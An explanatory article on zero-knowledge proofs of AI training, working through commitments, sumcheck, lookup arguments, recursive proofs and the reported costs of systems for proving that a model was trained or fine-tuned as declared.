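# Zero-knowledge proofs of AI training: what a proof establishes and what needs other evidence

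## Commitments, proofs and training runs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. Academic cryptographers developed the method in the 1980s, and blockchain developers have driven much of its improvement since. ISO (2026), the international standards body, has issued guidelines on using it to protect personal data. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover, usually the model's developer, shows that the model came out of a stated training procedure run on a particular data set, while keeping both the model and the data secret.

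### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the process of setting them. The developer starts from initial weights, usually random, and takes a small group of examples from the data, called a batch. The loss measures how far the model's outputs on that batch are from the desired ones. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The simplest optimiser multiplies the gradient by a small fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. More elaborate optimisers carry running averages from step to step, so anyone who wants to retrace the run needs those averages too. The developer then repeats the process with the next batch, for a very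 large number of steps in a big run.

Some choices in training are random, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A random seed, the starting number of a random-number generator, makes those choices repeatable. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The full sequence of weights, batches, gradients and updates is the training trace.

A model small enough to train by hand can illustrate all of this. It has one weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. The loss on an example $(x, y)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so the gradient is $(wx - y)x$. The learning rate is 0.1, the weight starts at 0, and training uses two examples, $(1, 2)$ and then $(2, 3)$, each as its own batch.

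- Step 1: the prediction is 0, the gradient is $(0 - 2) \cdot 1 = -2$, and the weight moves to $0 - 0.1 \cdot (-2) = 0.2$.
- Step 2: the prediction is $0.2 \cdot 2 = 0.4$, the gradient is $(0.4 - 3) \cdot 2 = -5.2$, and the weight moves to $0.2 + 0.52 = 0.72$.

Order matters. With the same two examples swapped, the weight goes from 0 to 0.6 and ends at 0.74.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

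Anyone who holds the two examples can repeat those steps and confirm the 0.72. For a commercial model, the outsider has neither the data nor the weights. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a proof system for a popular method of training decision trees, describes how a dishonest provider could then pass off a hand-built model as a trained one, add data it had no right to use or leave out some of the training without its clients being able to tell.

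Regulators have a similar problem. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues find three recurring demands in AI rules from several jurisdictions: good data sets (such as a demographically varied one for face recognition), the same procedure for every person the system evaluates, and privacy for the data and the model. An independent auditor could take the data and retrain the model, but retraining is expensive, models change constantly, the audited company pays the auditor, and some companies will not show their models even to auditors. Some of their reasons are sound. Privacy law may protect the data, the weights are valuable property, and people who know exactly how a model decides can game it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between cryptography and machine learning, add that published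 weights help malicious users as well as researchers.

So the outsider needs a way to check a computation on values that stay hidden. The first requirement is that these values cannot change, because a developer who could swap the data after each question could pass any check.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of practically any size into a short string, which is always 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. There are far more possible files than 32-byte strings, so some files must share a hash. The function is collision resistant if no efficient algorithm can find two inputs $m \neq m'$ with $H(m) = H(m')$. A developer who publishes such a hash of its weights cannot feasibly present different weights later that match it.

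It may not have hidden them. Suppose an outsider knows that the data in the example are two pairs of single digits. There are only 10,000 such data sets, and a laptop can hash them all in a moment and see which one matches. Cryptography notes from Stanford University rule out the bare hash as a commitment for this reason: the message may be too easy to guess. The remedy is to hash the message together with a long random string $r$ and publish

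$$\mathsf{com} = H(m, r).$$

This is a commitment. To open it, the prover reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the hash. Boneh and Chen (2025), in *Applied Zero Knowledge Proofs*, define the two properties it needs:

- Binding: the prover cannot open one commitment to two different messages. Formally, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of producing $m_0 \neq m_1$ and strings $r_0, r_1$ such that both pairs open the same $\mathsf{com}$.
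- Hiding: the commitment gives no clue to the message. Formally, for any two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ and any observer $A$ who outputs 0 or 1, the probabilities that $A$ outputs 1 on a commitment to $m_0$ and on a commitment to $m_1$ differ by a negligible amount.

A probability is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security level (roughly, the key length) increases. A short commitment cannot bind a prover with unlimited computing power, because many large files map to the same 32-byte string and such a prover could search until it found two that match. The guarantee therefore covers only provers with realistic computing power.

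One flat hash is clumsy for a data set with billions of entries, because checking a single entry means rehashing everything. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes neighbouring pairs of entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This value, the root, is the commitment. With eight entries, $v_0$ to $v_7$, the prover can show that $v_3$ has a certain value by sending it with three others: its neighbour $v_2$, the hash of the pair $v_0, v_1$, and the hash covering $v_4$ to $v_7$. The verifier hashes upwards three times and compares the result with the root. Checking one of $n$ entries takes $\log_2 n$ extra values, or about forty for a trillion entries. The simple tree is binding but not hiding, because the verifier also sees $v_2$. The usual fix is to commit to each entry with its own random string before building the tree.

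### Statement, witness and relation

Once the data and weights are fixed, the claim about them must be stated exactly. The statement is the public claim, including its public inputs and commitments. The witness is the set of private values that make the statement true. The relation $R$ is the rule for which witnesses fit which statements, formally a set of permitted pairs $(s, z)$ of statement $s$ and witness $z$. Terms vary slightly; for example, ZKProof, a community effort that maintains a reference document on these proofs, uses "instance" for the public inputs alone.

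For the one-weight run, write $D$ for the two examples in order and $\rho$ and $r$ for two random strings. The developer publishes $c_D = H(D, \rho)$ and $c_w = H(w_2, r)$, where $w_2$ is the final weight. The relation holds when both commitments open correctly and

$$w_1 = 0 - 0.1\,(0 \cdot x_1 - y_1)\,x_1, \qquad w_2 = w_1 - 0.1\,(w_1 x_2 - y_2)\,x_2.$$

| Item | Value in the example | Status |
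|---|---|---|
| Model, loss and update rule | $wx$, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, gradient step | public |
| Learning rate, starting weight, number of steps | 0.1, 0, 2 | public |
| Commitments $c_D$ and $c_w$ | two 32-byte strings | public |
| Examples in order | (1, 2), (2, 3) | witness, committed in $c_D$ |
| Final weight | 0.72 | witness, committed in $c_w$ |
| Middle weight | 0.2 | witness |
| Random strings $\rho$ and $r$ | long random values | witness |

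Melissaris and colleagues define a relation of the same form for decision trees. The public part consists of a commitment to the model and a commitment to the data. The private part, the witness, consists of the model, the data set and two random strings. The relation requires that the training algorithm produce that model from that data. Larger systems include more in the witness. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which describes a scheme for proving that a developer adapted an existing language model as stated, includes the batches, the intermediate values inside the network and the state of the optimiser. The proof fails if a sample is swapped, an update is reordered or a setting is changed, just as a developer who committed to the examples in the stated order and to a final weight of 0.74 would have no valid witness.

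The designers of a proof system choose what to make public and what to keep private. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for large language models, leaves the architecture, the training objective and the text sequences used in the check public, and commits to the weights and every intermediate value. The original training data enter that proof only through their effect on the weights. Two systems can both be called "proof of training" and use rather different relations, so the relation is worth reading first.

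### What a proof guarantees

Stanford University's *Interactive Proofs and Zero Knowledge* (2025) works through a classic protocol that shows how a proof can convince a verifier without revealing the prover's secret. The prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of every point, and lets the verifier pick one line at random. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that line, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. They repeat this with a fresh shuffle each time.

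If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail. In a network with ten lines, each round catches a cheating prover with probability at least one in ten, so after 100 rounds the chance of escaping detection is at most $0.9^{100}$, about 3 in 100,000. The verifier sees only pairs of different random colours, which it could have made up itself. In principle, this method also covers training, because a standard result translates any claim with an efficiently checkable witness into a colouring problem. Nobody would prove a training run this way, and "What a proof of training states and how it is checked" describes the systems built for the purpose.

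The protocol has the properties that cryptographers ask of every such system.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Formally, if $(s, z) \in R$ and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability 1, or very nearly 1 in some systems.

Soundness means that a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted only with a small, stated probability. Formally, if no $z$ exists with $(s, z) \in R$, the verifier accepts with at most negligible probability, whatever the prover does. A system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power is strictly called an "argument", but most people, including ZKProof, use "proof" for both.

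Knowledge soundness is a stronger property, which requires that a prover whose proof is accepted have access to a valid witness. Formally, there is an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, that can run and rewind any successful prover to obtain a $z$ such that $(s, z) \in R$. In the colouring protocol, the extractor would repeatedly rewind the prover to the point just after it made its commitments, asking about a different line each time until it had covered them all.

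Proofs of training depend mainly on this stronger property. With a perfectly hiding commitment scheme, every commitment is compatible with every data set, given the right random string. So some data, weights and random strings that fit the pair $c_D, c_w$ always exist, even if the developer never trained anything. Proving only that such a witness exists is therefore useless to an outsider, who cares whether the prover has one.

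Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, there is an efficient algorithm, the simulator, that receives only $s$ and produces transcripts that no efficient observer can distinguish from real ones. The verifier could therefore have produced anything it gets from the exchange without the prover. The Stanford course defines this property for verifiers who follow the protocol, and full zero knowledge extends the requirement to verifiers who don't.

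A proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation. Zcash, a cryptocurrency project built on such proofs, formally defines "short" to mean that the proof's length grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size of the computation. Succinctness and zero knowledge are separate properties, but the terms are often confused. Allen and colleagues note that much of what the blockchain industry sells as "ZK" is succinct and hides nothing. A zero-knowledge proof can also be slow to check compared with the computation. Garg and colleagues proved the training of a simple statistical model on 250,000 records in zero knowledge, with a proof just under a tenth the size of the data. Training took two to three seconds, making the proof took about an hour, and checking it took a few minutes. Retraining would have been faster for a verifier with the data, but the proof was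 meant for a verifier without it.

In the colouring protocol, the prover and verifier have to exchange messages. Most practical systems replace the verifier's random questions with ones that the prover derives by hashing its own messages, so the whole proof is a single file that anyone can check later.

### Numbers and the world

If the verifier accepts such a file for the one-weight run, then, barring the small probability of error that soundness allows, the prover had two examples and a weight that match the commitments, and two update steps on those examples produce that weight. The proof doesn't show whether the steps were computed in a data centre or by hand.

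The proof does not show that anyone measured $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$. A developer who wanted a weight of 0.72 could keep the first example and invent $(1, 5.4)$ as the second, since those two also lead to 0.72, and the proof would still be valid. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which uses these proofs to certify how well a model will do on new data, explicitly excludes from its threat model a provider who freely chooses or forges the committed data set.

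A signature on the input data lets a proof establish somewhat more. ZKProof gives the example of a customer who proves being over 18 by showing, in zero knowledge, a birth date signed by a public authority. The relation can include the signature check, which is a computation, but not whether the authority recorded the right date. Allen and colleagues make the same distinction for data from the web, where cryptography can establish that a weather report came from a particular site but not that it rained.

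Many of the questions people ask about training runs appear to concern facts about the world rather than facts about numbers. They ask whether the run finished before a certain date, which machines did it, and whether the 0.72 in the commitment is the weight that customers actually get. They also ask whether the developer trained something else in another building, or used enough computation for a law to apply. Even the identity of the prover is uncertain. Zcash warns that someone who did not make a proof may be able to replay it as their own.

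## What a proof of training states and how it is checked

### The proof-of-training relation

The relation for the one-weight run extends to a run of any size. Suppose a developer declares a procedure: an architecture, a loss, an optimiser, a learning rate $\eta_t$ for each step and a number of steps $T$. It also declares a random seed $\sigma$, and it publishes commitments $c_D$, $c_0$ and $c_T$ to the data $D$, the starting weights $W_0$ and the final weights $W_T$. All of this together is the statement. The witness consists of the data, the weights after every step, the optimiser's running averages $s_t$, the intermediate values inside the network and the random strings that open the commitments. The relation holds when the commitments open correctly and, for every step $t$ from 0 to $T-1$,

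$$B_t = \mathrm{Sample}(D, \sigma, t), \qquad (W_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Opt}\big(W_t,\ s_t,\ \nabla L(W_t; B_t),\ \eta_t\big).$$

The first equation determines the examples in the batch $B_t$, and the second is the update. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined zero-knowledge proofs of training and the security guarantees they should provide.

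In the one-weight example, $T$ is 2, $W_0$ is 0, and the seed determines only the order of the two examples. Seed 0 gives the listed order and seed 1 the reverse. With seed 0 in the statement, 0.72 is the only final weight that satisfies the relation. If the seed were part of the witness, the developer could prove either 0.72 or 0.74 without having to reveal that it had a choice. In a real run, a developer who picks its own seed can likewise train several times and prove whichever run it likes best. The verifier can reduce this freedom by contributing to the seed after the developer has committed to the data.

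The starting weights matter even more. Two steps on the listed examples turn a starting weight of $w_0$ into $0.54\,w_0 + 0.72$. A developer who can commit to any $w_0$ can therefore reach any final weight. Starting from 10, for example, gives 6.12. Nobody can invert a large network this easily, but the developer can instead take weights it has already trained on undeclared data, commit to them as $W_0$, and run a few declared steps. A useful statement must therefore require $W_0$ to be either derived from the seed or made public. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes the second approach, starting from a public model.

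Designers can also add conditions to the relation. The same scheme counts the data used from each source, and the proof fails if training uses more from a source than its declared quota. Other systems prove that training was differentially private, meaning that the developer capped each example's influence on the gradient and added random noise. This limits what the finished model can reveal about any one example.

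Any verifier needs to know the procedure it is checking. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, because the public checking algorithm encodes it, and that companies often treat this procedure as a trade secret.

### From a training step to equations

Proof systems work with equations over a finite field. The simplest finite field is the set of whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, where any sum or product that reaches $p$ is replaced by its remainder after division by $p$. Division also works, because every number except 0 has an inverse. The prover must first convert fractions such as 0.72 to whole numbers by multiplying them by a fixed scale factor.

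Take a scale of 100 for the weights, so that 0.2 becomes 20, and take $p = 1009$. Multiplying the second update through by 10 removes the learning rate of 0.1, and the prover can split what remains into small equations:

$$a = W_1 x_2 = 20 \cdot 2 = 40$$
$$e = a - 100\,y_2 = 40 - 300 = -260 \equiv 749$$
$$g = e\,x_2 = 749 \cdot 2 = 1498 \equiv 489$$
$$10\,W_2 = 10\,W_1 - g = 200 - 489 = -289 \equiv 720$$

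The last line gives $W_2 = 72$, which stands for 0.72. Negative numbers appear as large ones, which causes no trouble as long as $p$ is larger than the range of values the computation can produce. Real systems use fields much larger than they need. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025; since renamed VeriLoRA), a proof system for fine-tuning language models, uses a field with about $2^{254}$ elements.

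The division by 10 was exact here, but it usually leaves a remainder. If the right-hand side had been 725, the correct result would be 72 with a remainder of 5, and the equation would become $10\,W_2 + q = 725$ with $q$ between 0 and 9. Without a range check on $q$, a cheating prover could claim $W_2 = 500$ and $q = 770$, since $5{,}770$ also leaves a remainder of 725 when divided by 1009. The developer could use the same method to end the run with any weight it liked.

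Scaled whole numbers also differ from the floating-point numbers that training hardware uses. The section "What acceptance of a proof rests on" covers this difference.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. If a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by its weights $W$ to get $Z = XW$, and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $Z$, the backward pass needs two more products: $X^\top G$, which is the gradient for the weights, and $G W^\top$, which goes to the layer below. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, or about 69 billion for $n = 4096$, which is far too many to prove one by one.

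Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found in the 1970s that checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. To check the claim $C = AB$, choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or $3n^2$ steps, about 50 million for $n = 4096$. A small case shows how it works:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

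With $r = (2, 3)$, the vector $Br$ is $(28, 38)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(104, 236)$. Multiplying $C$ by $r$ also gives $(104, 236)$, so the true product passes. If a cheating prover had written 51 in place of 50, the claimed matrix times $r$ would be $(104, 239)$, and the check would fail.

The check would have missed the error for some choices of $r$. With $r = (1, 0)$, the wrong column is multiplied by 0 and both sides equal $(19, 43)$. The check misses the error whenever the second entry of $r$ is 0, which has probability $1/p$ if the verifier draws the entries at random from the field. For any wrong matrix, the chance of a miss is at most $1/p$, because the difference between the claimed and the true product has at least one nonzero row, and only a fraction $1/p$ of vectors give zero when multiplied by that row. For $p$ near $2^{254}$, this chance is negligible.

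The prover must not know $r$ in advance. If it knew that the verifier would choose $(2, 3)$, it could replace the second row of $C$ with $(46, 48)$, which also gives 236. So the prover commits to all three matrices before the random values are chosen.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds's check requires seeing the matrices, which the verifier of a training run cannot do. Most provers for large models therefore use sumcheck, a protocol from around 1990 that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at a single point.

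The first step is to turn each matrix into a formula. With the rows and columns of $A$ numbered 0 and 1, the formula $\tilde A(u, w) = 1 + 2u + w$ gives the correct entry at each of the four positions. For example, row 0, column 1 gives 2, and row 1, column 0 gives 3. The formula also gives a value when $u$ and $w$ are other field elements, such as 2 or 700, which makes random checks possible. Cryptographers call this formula the multilinear extension of the matrix. The extensions of $B$ and $C$ are $\tilde B(w, v) = 5 + 2w + v$ and $\tilde C(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv$. Larger matrices need more variables, one for each binary digit of a row or column number.

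If $C = AB$, then for every $u$ and $v$

$$\tilde C(u, v) = \sum_{w \in \{0,1\}} \tilde A(u, w)\,\tilde B(w, v).$$

The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The prover commits to the three formulas. The verifier picks a random point, say $u = 2$, $v = 3$, and the prover claims $\tilde C(2, 3) = 100$.
2. At that point the sum over $w$ has the terms $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, where $g(w) = (5 + w)(8 + 2w) = 40 + 18w + 2w^2$. The prover sends the three coefficients of $g$.
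3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$.
4. It picks a random value for $w$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 144$.
5. The prover opens $\tilde A(2, 4) = 9$ and $\tilde B(4, 3) = 16$ from its commitments, and the verifier checks that $9 \cdot 16 = 144$. The prover also opens $\tilde C(2, 3)$.

The prover with 51 in the corner would have a different formula for $C$, which equals 106 at the random point. To pass step 3, the prover would need a false polynomial with $g(0) + g(1) = 106$, such as $40 + 18w + 8w^2$. But two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial has at most a $2/p$ chance of getting past step 4. At $w = 4$ it gives 240, and the check in step 5 fails.

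If the matrices have an inner dimension of 4,096 ($2^{12}$), the sum runs over twelve binary variables and the protocol takes twelve rounds. In each round, the prover sends one short polynomial and the verifier sets one more variable to a random value. The prover works through the whole table in the first round, half of it in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The verifier does almost no computation until the end, when it needs one value from each matrix.

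Those last values come from a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover commit to a whole table and later open its formula at any single point, with a short proof that the value is right. The opened values and the coefficients of $g$ reveal a little about the matrices, so plain sumcheck is not zero knowledge. Liao and colleagues, like others, use hiding commitments for these values as well.

### Lookup tables for non-linear functions

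Between matrix products, networks apply functions that don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The usual way to prove that such a function was applied correctly is to publish a table of all permitted input-output pairs and prove that every pair in the computation appears in it.

For inputs from $-2$ to 2, the ReLU table contains $(-2, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. Suppose the secret computation used $(-1, 0)$ once and $(2, 2)$ twice. The prover commits to those pairs and to the number of times it used each row of the table. The verifier then picks a random $\alpha$, which squeezes each pair $(x, y)$ into the single number $x + \alpha y$. With $\alpha = 10$ the table becomes $-2, -1, 0, 11, 22$ and the secret list becomes $-1, 22, 22$. Writing $s_i$ for the secret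 numbers, $t_j$ for the table and $m_j$ for the counts, the prover now has to show for a second random value $\beta$ that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}.$$

With $\beta = 3$, both sides come to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{25}$. A prover who claimed that ReLU of $-1$ is 1 would have 9 in its secret list, and the left side would contain $1/(\beta + 9)$. No table entry produces that term, so the two sides can agree for only a few values of $\beta$, whatever counts the prover committed to. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can prove the identity without revealing the list.

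Large inputs would need tables too large to use, so Liao and colleagues limit each table to 65,536 rows and break the inputs up. For SwiGLU, the activation in the Llama models, they write each input as a multiple of a fixed number plus a remainder and look up the function's value at the multiple. Further lookups show that the two parts add up to the input and that the remainder lies in its permitted range. The lookup on the remainder also provides the range check that the rounding example needed. Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, requires exponentials over a very wide range. Since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, they split each exponent into five digits, look up an exponential for each digit, and prove that the five results were multiplied correctly.

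Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handled ReLU in another way. For each input $z$, their prover commits to its absolute value $z'$ and to a bit $b$ that is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover both directions of the computation:

$$z = (2b - 1)\,z', \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = b\,z', \qquad g_{\text{in}} = b\,g_{\text{out}},$$

where $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient that arrives from the layer above and $g_{\text{in}}$ the one that goes on down. The extra commitments have a useful side effect. Training has to go through layers and steps in order, but once the prover has committed to the values on both sides of every activation, the matrix products in between no longer depend on one another. Sun and colleagues stack products of the same shape from different layers and steps into one large array and prove them with a single sumcheck. Stacking $N$ products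 adds only about $\log N$ to the length of the proof.

### One proof for many steps

A developer could prove a run of $T$ steps with $T$ proofs, one for each step. The commitment to the weights at the end of step $t$ must be the same as the commitment to the weights at the start of step $t+1$, and the commitments to the optimiser's state must match in the same way. Otherwise the developer could prove one step from one run and the next step from another. In the one-weight example, it could prove that step 1 leads to 0.2, then start step 2 from a different weight and reach whatever final weight it wanted.

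The system by Liao and colleagues outputs a set of proofs of this kind, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. They report that checking takes 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step. At that rate, checking a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about half an hour to an hour.

Recursion removes this growth. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can include it in the next relation. The proof for step $t+1$ then establishes that one training step leads from the weights in $c_t$ to those in $c_{t+1}$, and that the prover has a valid proof that the declared procedure leads from $c_0$ to $c_t$. The verifier checks only the last proof, which covers the entire run.

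Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built Kaizen on this principle in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. The prover makes a sumcheck-based proof for each step and composes it with the proof for all earlier steps. Every step ends with a complete proof of the run so far, so the developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the length of the run.

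Putting a whole verifier inside every step takes a lot of computation, and folding is a variant that takes less. It uses a random multiplier to merge two claims of the same form into one, much as Freivalds's random vector merges the columns of a matrix, so only the merged claim has to be proved at the end. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes folding the step proofs into one certificate for each pass through the data, then folding those certificates into one for the run.

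### What the systems cost

The table gives the costs that the designers report. The figures come from different machines and security settings, so small differences mean nothing.

| Source and system | What the developer trains | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 262,144 records with 1,024 features each | About an hour, plus up to 10 minutes, for the whole run | Under a minute |
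| Sun and colleagues, zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million weights, batches of 64 | Under 1 second per step | Not comparable |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, Kaizen | VGG-11 image network, 10 million weights, batches of 16 | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds for the run |
| Liao and colleagues, VeriLoRA | Adapters for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one example per batch | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus 156 to 554 for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step |
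| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapters for a language model, sequences of 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds for the run |

Garg and colleagues kept their proof practical by choosing logistic regression, a very simple model with one weight per feature and no hidden layers. They also put most of the work into an early, hour-long phase that depends on the data but not on the model, so only the last ten minutes have to wait for the trained model. The prover can stream the computation, so its memory does not have to grow with the size of the training run.

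Kaizen's proving time is much longer than zkDL's, although both networks have 10 million weights. This is partly because Kaizen's network, VGG-11, is convolutional and uses each weight many times per image. Kaizen's time also includes recursion, which zkDL does not use. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and needs at least 224 times less memory. *zkLLMPoT* later gives a figure for Kaizen of about 15 minutes per step. Even at that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months if the prover handled them one after another.

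### Fine-tuning language models

VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* both prove fine-tuning done with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

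The proof shrinks by a smaller factor. To find the gradient for an adapter near the bottom of the network, the developer still has to run the whole model forwards and pass gradients back through every layer above the adapter, and the proof must cover all of this computation. Most of the saving comes from committing to the frozen weights once and reusing that commitment in every step.

Liao and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and OPT families on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. They adapted only one matrix in each layer's attention mechanism, the value projection, and updated it by plain gradient descent, although fine-tuning language models usually involves a more complex optimiser, AdamW. Proving a step on one example took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 for the largest. Computing the commitments took longer, and most of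 that time probably recurs, because they cover the intermediate values of the computation, which are new in every step. Proving and commitment times add up to roughly 5 to 13 minutes per step.

In their November 2026 survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang put the overhead at about a thousand times the plain training step. They also report new measurements of VeriLoRA on an 80-gigabyte A100. For a model with 7 billion weights, a step took 38 seconds with a text of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), 76 seconds with 512 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048. They give much higher ratios for these runs, from 5,000 to 11,100 times the plain step.

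The higher ratios are hard to believe. At 2,048 tokens, a ratio of 11,100 implies that the plain step takes 23 milliseconds. Running a 7-billion-weight model forwards and backwards on 2,048 tokens takes about 55 trillion operations, even with frozen weights. An A100 needs at least 0.18 seconds to do that at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. The baseline may cover only part of a step. With a baseline of 0.18 seconds, the ratio is at most about 1,400, which is consistent with the original figure of a thousand.

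Checking was also slower in these tests. It took 12 to 40 seconds per step, while Liao and colleagues report 2.2 seconds for the same model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports far shorter times, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on two to four 80-gigabyte cards, for adapters of rank 8 and 16, with AdamW as the optimiser and a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes. These times don't show whether it is faster than VeriLoRA, because proving time rises steeply with model size and Xia and colleagues list the paper's model size as not reported. The scheme also replaces some functions with approximations that are easier to prove. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

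A thousandfold overhead is tolerable for some purposes. At the speed that Xia and colleagues measured, a bank that fine-tunes a 7-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens, one per step, would need about 70 hours of proving on one card, not counting the commitments. The bank could divide the steps among several cards, because it knows the weights at every step once training is over. If proving time grows in proportion to batch size, the same number of steps with 64 examples each would take one card about six months.

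### Where the time goes, and full training

Xia and colleagues trace the overhead to several causes. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, but field elements in systems such as VeriLoRA have about 256 bits, so the parts of the chip built for AI are mostly unused during proving. The witness is also much bigger than the model. One fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and it fits on one card only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. The prover must also commit to this data and later open the commitments.

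Their measurements show how much the frozen weights help. For the 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitments to the weights takes 11.5 seconds whether the text has 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the commitments to intermediate values takes 6 seconds at 64 tokens and 55 seconds at 2,048. Full training would lose much of the advantage because every matrix changes in every step and needs a new commitment. It would also add the largest gradient product, $X^\top G$, to the proof for every layer.

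That probably explains why nobody appears to have built a proof system for full training of a large language model. The two language-model systems that Xia and colleagues list under training both prove the training of adapters. In the same survey, the system that proves differentially private training step by step handles up to 11.2 million weights, at 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes a proof of every backward pass at the scale of a language model as impractical with current techniques. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reached a similar conclusion about existing systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, from June 2026. They cite an estimate that proving frontier training would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Even a factor of 1,000 would be too expensive. They put the training of Llama 3.1,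 which has 405 billion weights, at $60 million to $120 million, so at that factor a full proof would cost $60 billion to $120 billion. Their proposal avoids this cost by proving only a random sample of the computation ("Tying proofs to a physical training run").

Better hardware should bring the factor down, though perhaps more slowly than one would expect from the headline figures. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerator designs, only three of which had been tested on any neural network. Speeding up one part of a proof also tends to leave another part as the bottleneck. One design made sumcheck almost 8 times faster, but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

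### Proving that a model is near the optimum

All the systems so far follow the path from $W_0$ to $W_T$. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove something else: that the committed model lies within a stated distance of the best possible model for the committed data. If $w^*$ is the set of weights with the lowest loss on $D$, the claim is

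$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The prover doesn't have to reproduce the steps that led to $w$. A standard fact about convex functions, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, shows how this can work. If a loss curves upwards by at least $\mu$ everywhere, then

$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\mu},$$

so a small gradient is enough to show that the optimum is close. Computing that gradient takes one pass through the data, whether training took ten steps or ten million. The statement that Tan and colleagues prove has a size that does not depend on the number of steps either.

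For the one-weight model, the total loss on the two examples is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2w-3)^2$. Its gradient is $5w - 8$, so the optimum is 1.6 and $\mu$ is 5. At $w = 0.72$, the gradient is $-4.4$ and the distance from the optimum is $4.4/5 = 0.88$. The developer who stopped after two steps has a valid proof of training but could not prove that its model is within 0.05 of the optimum.

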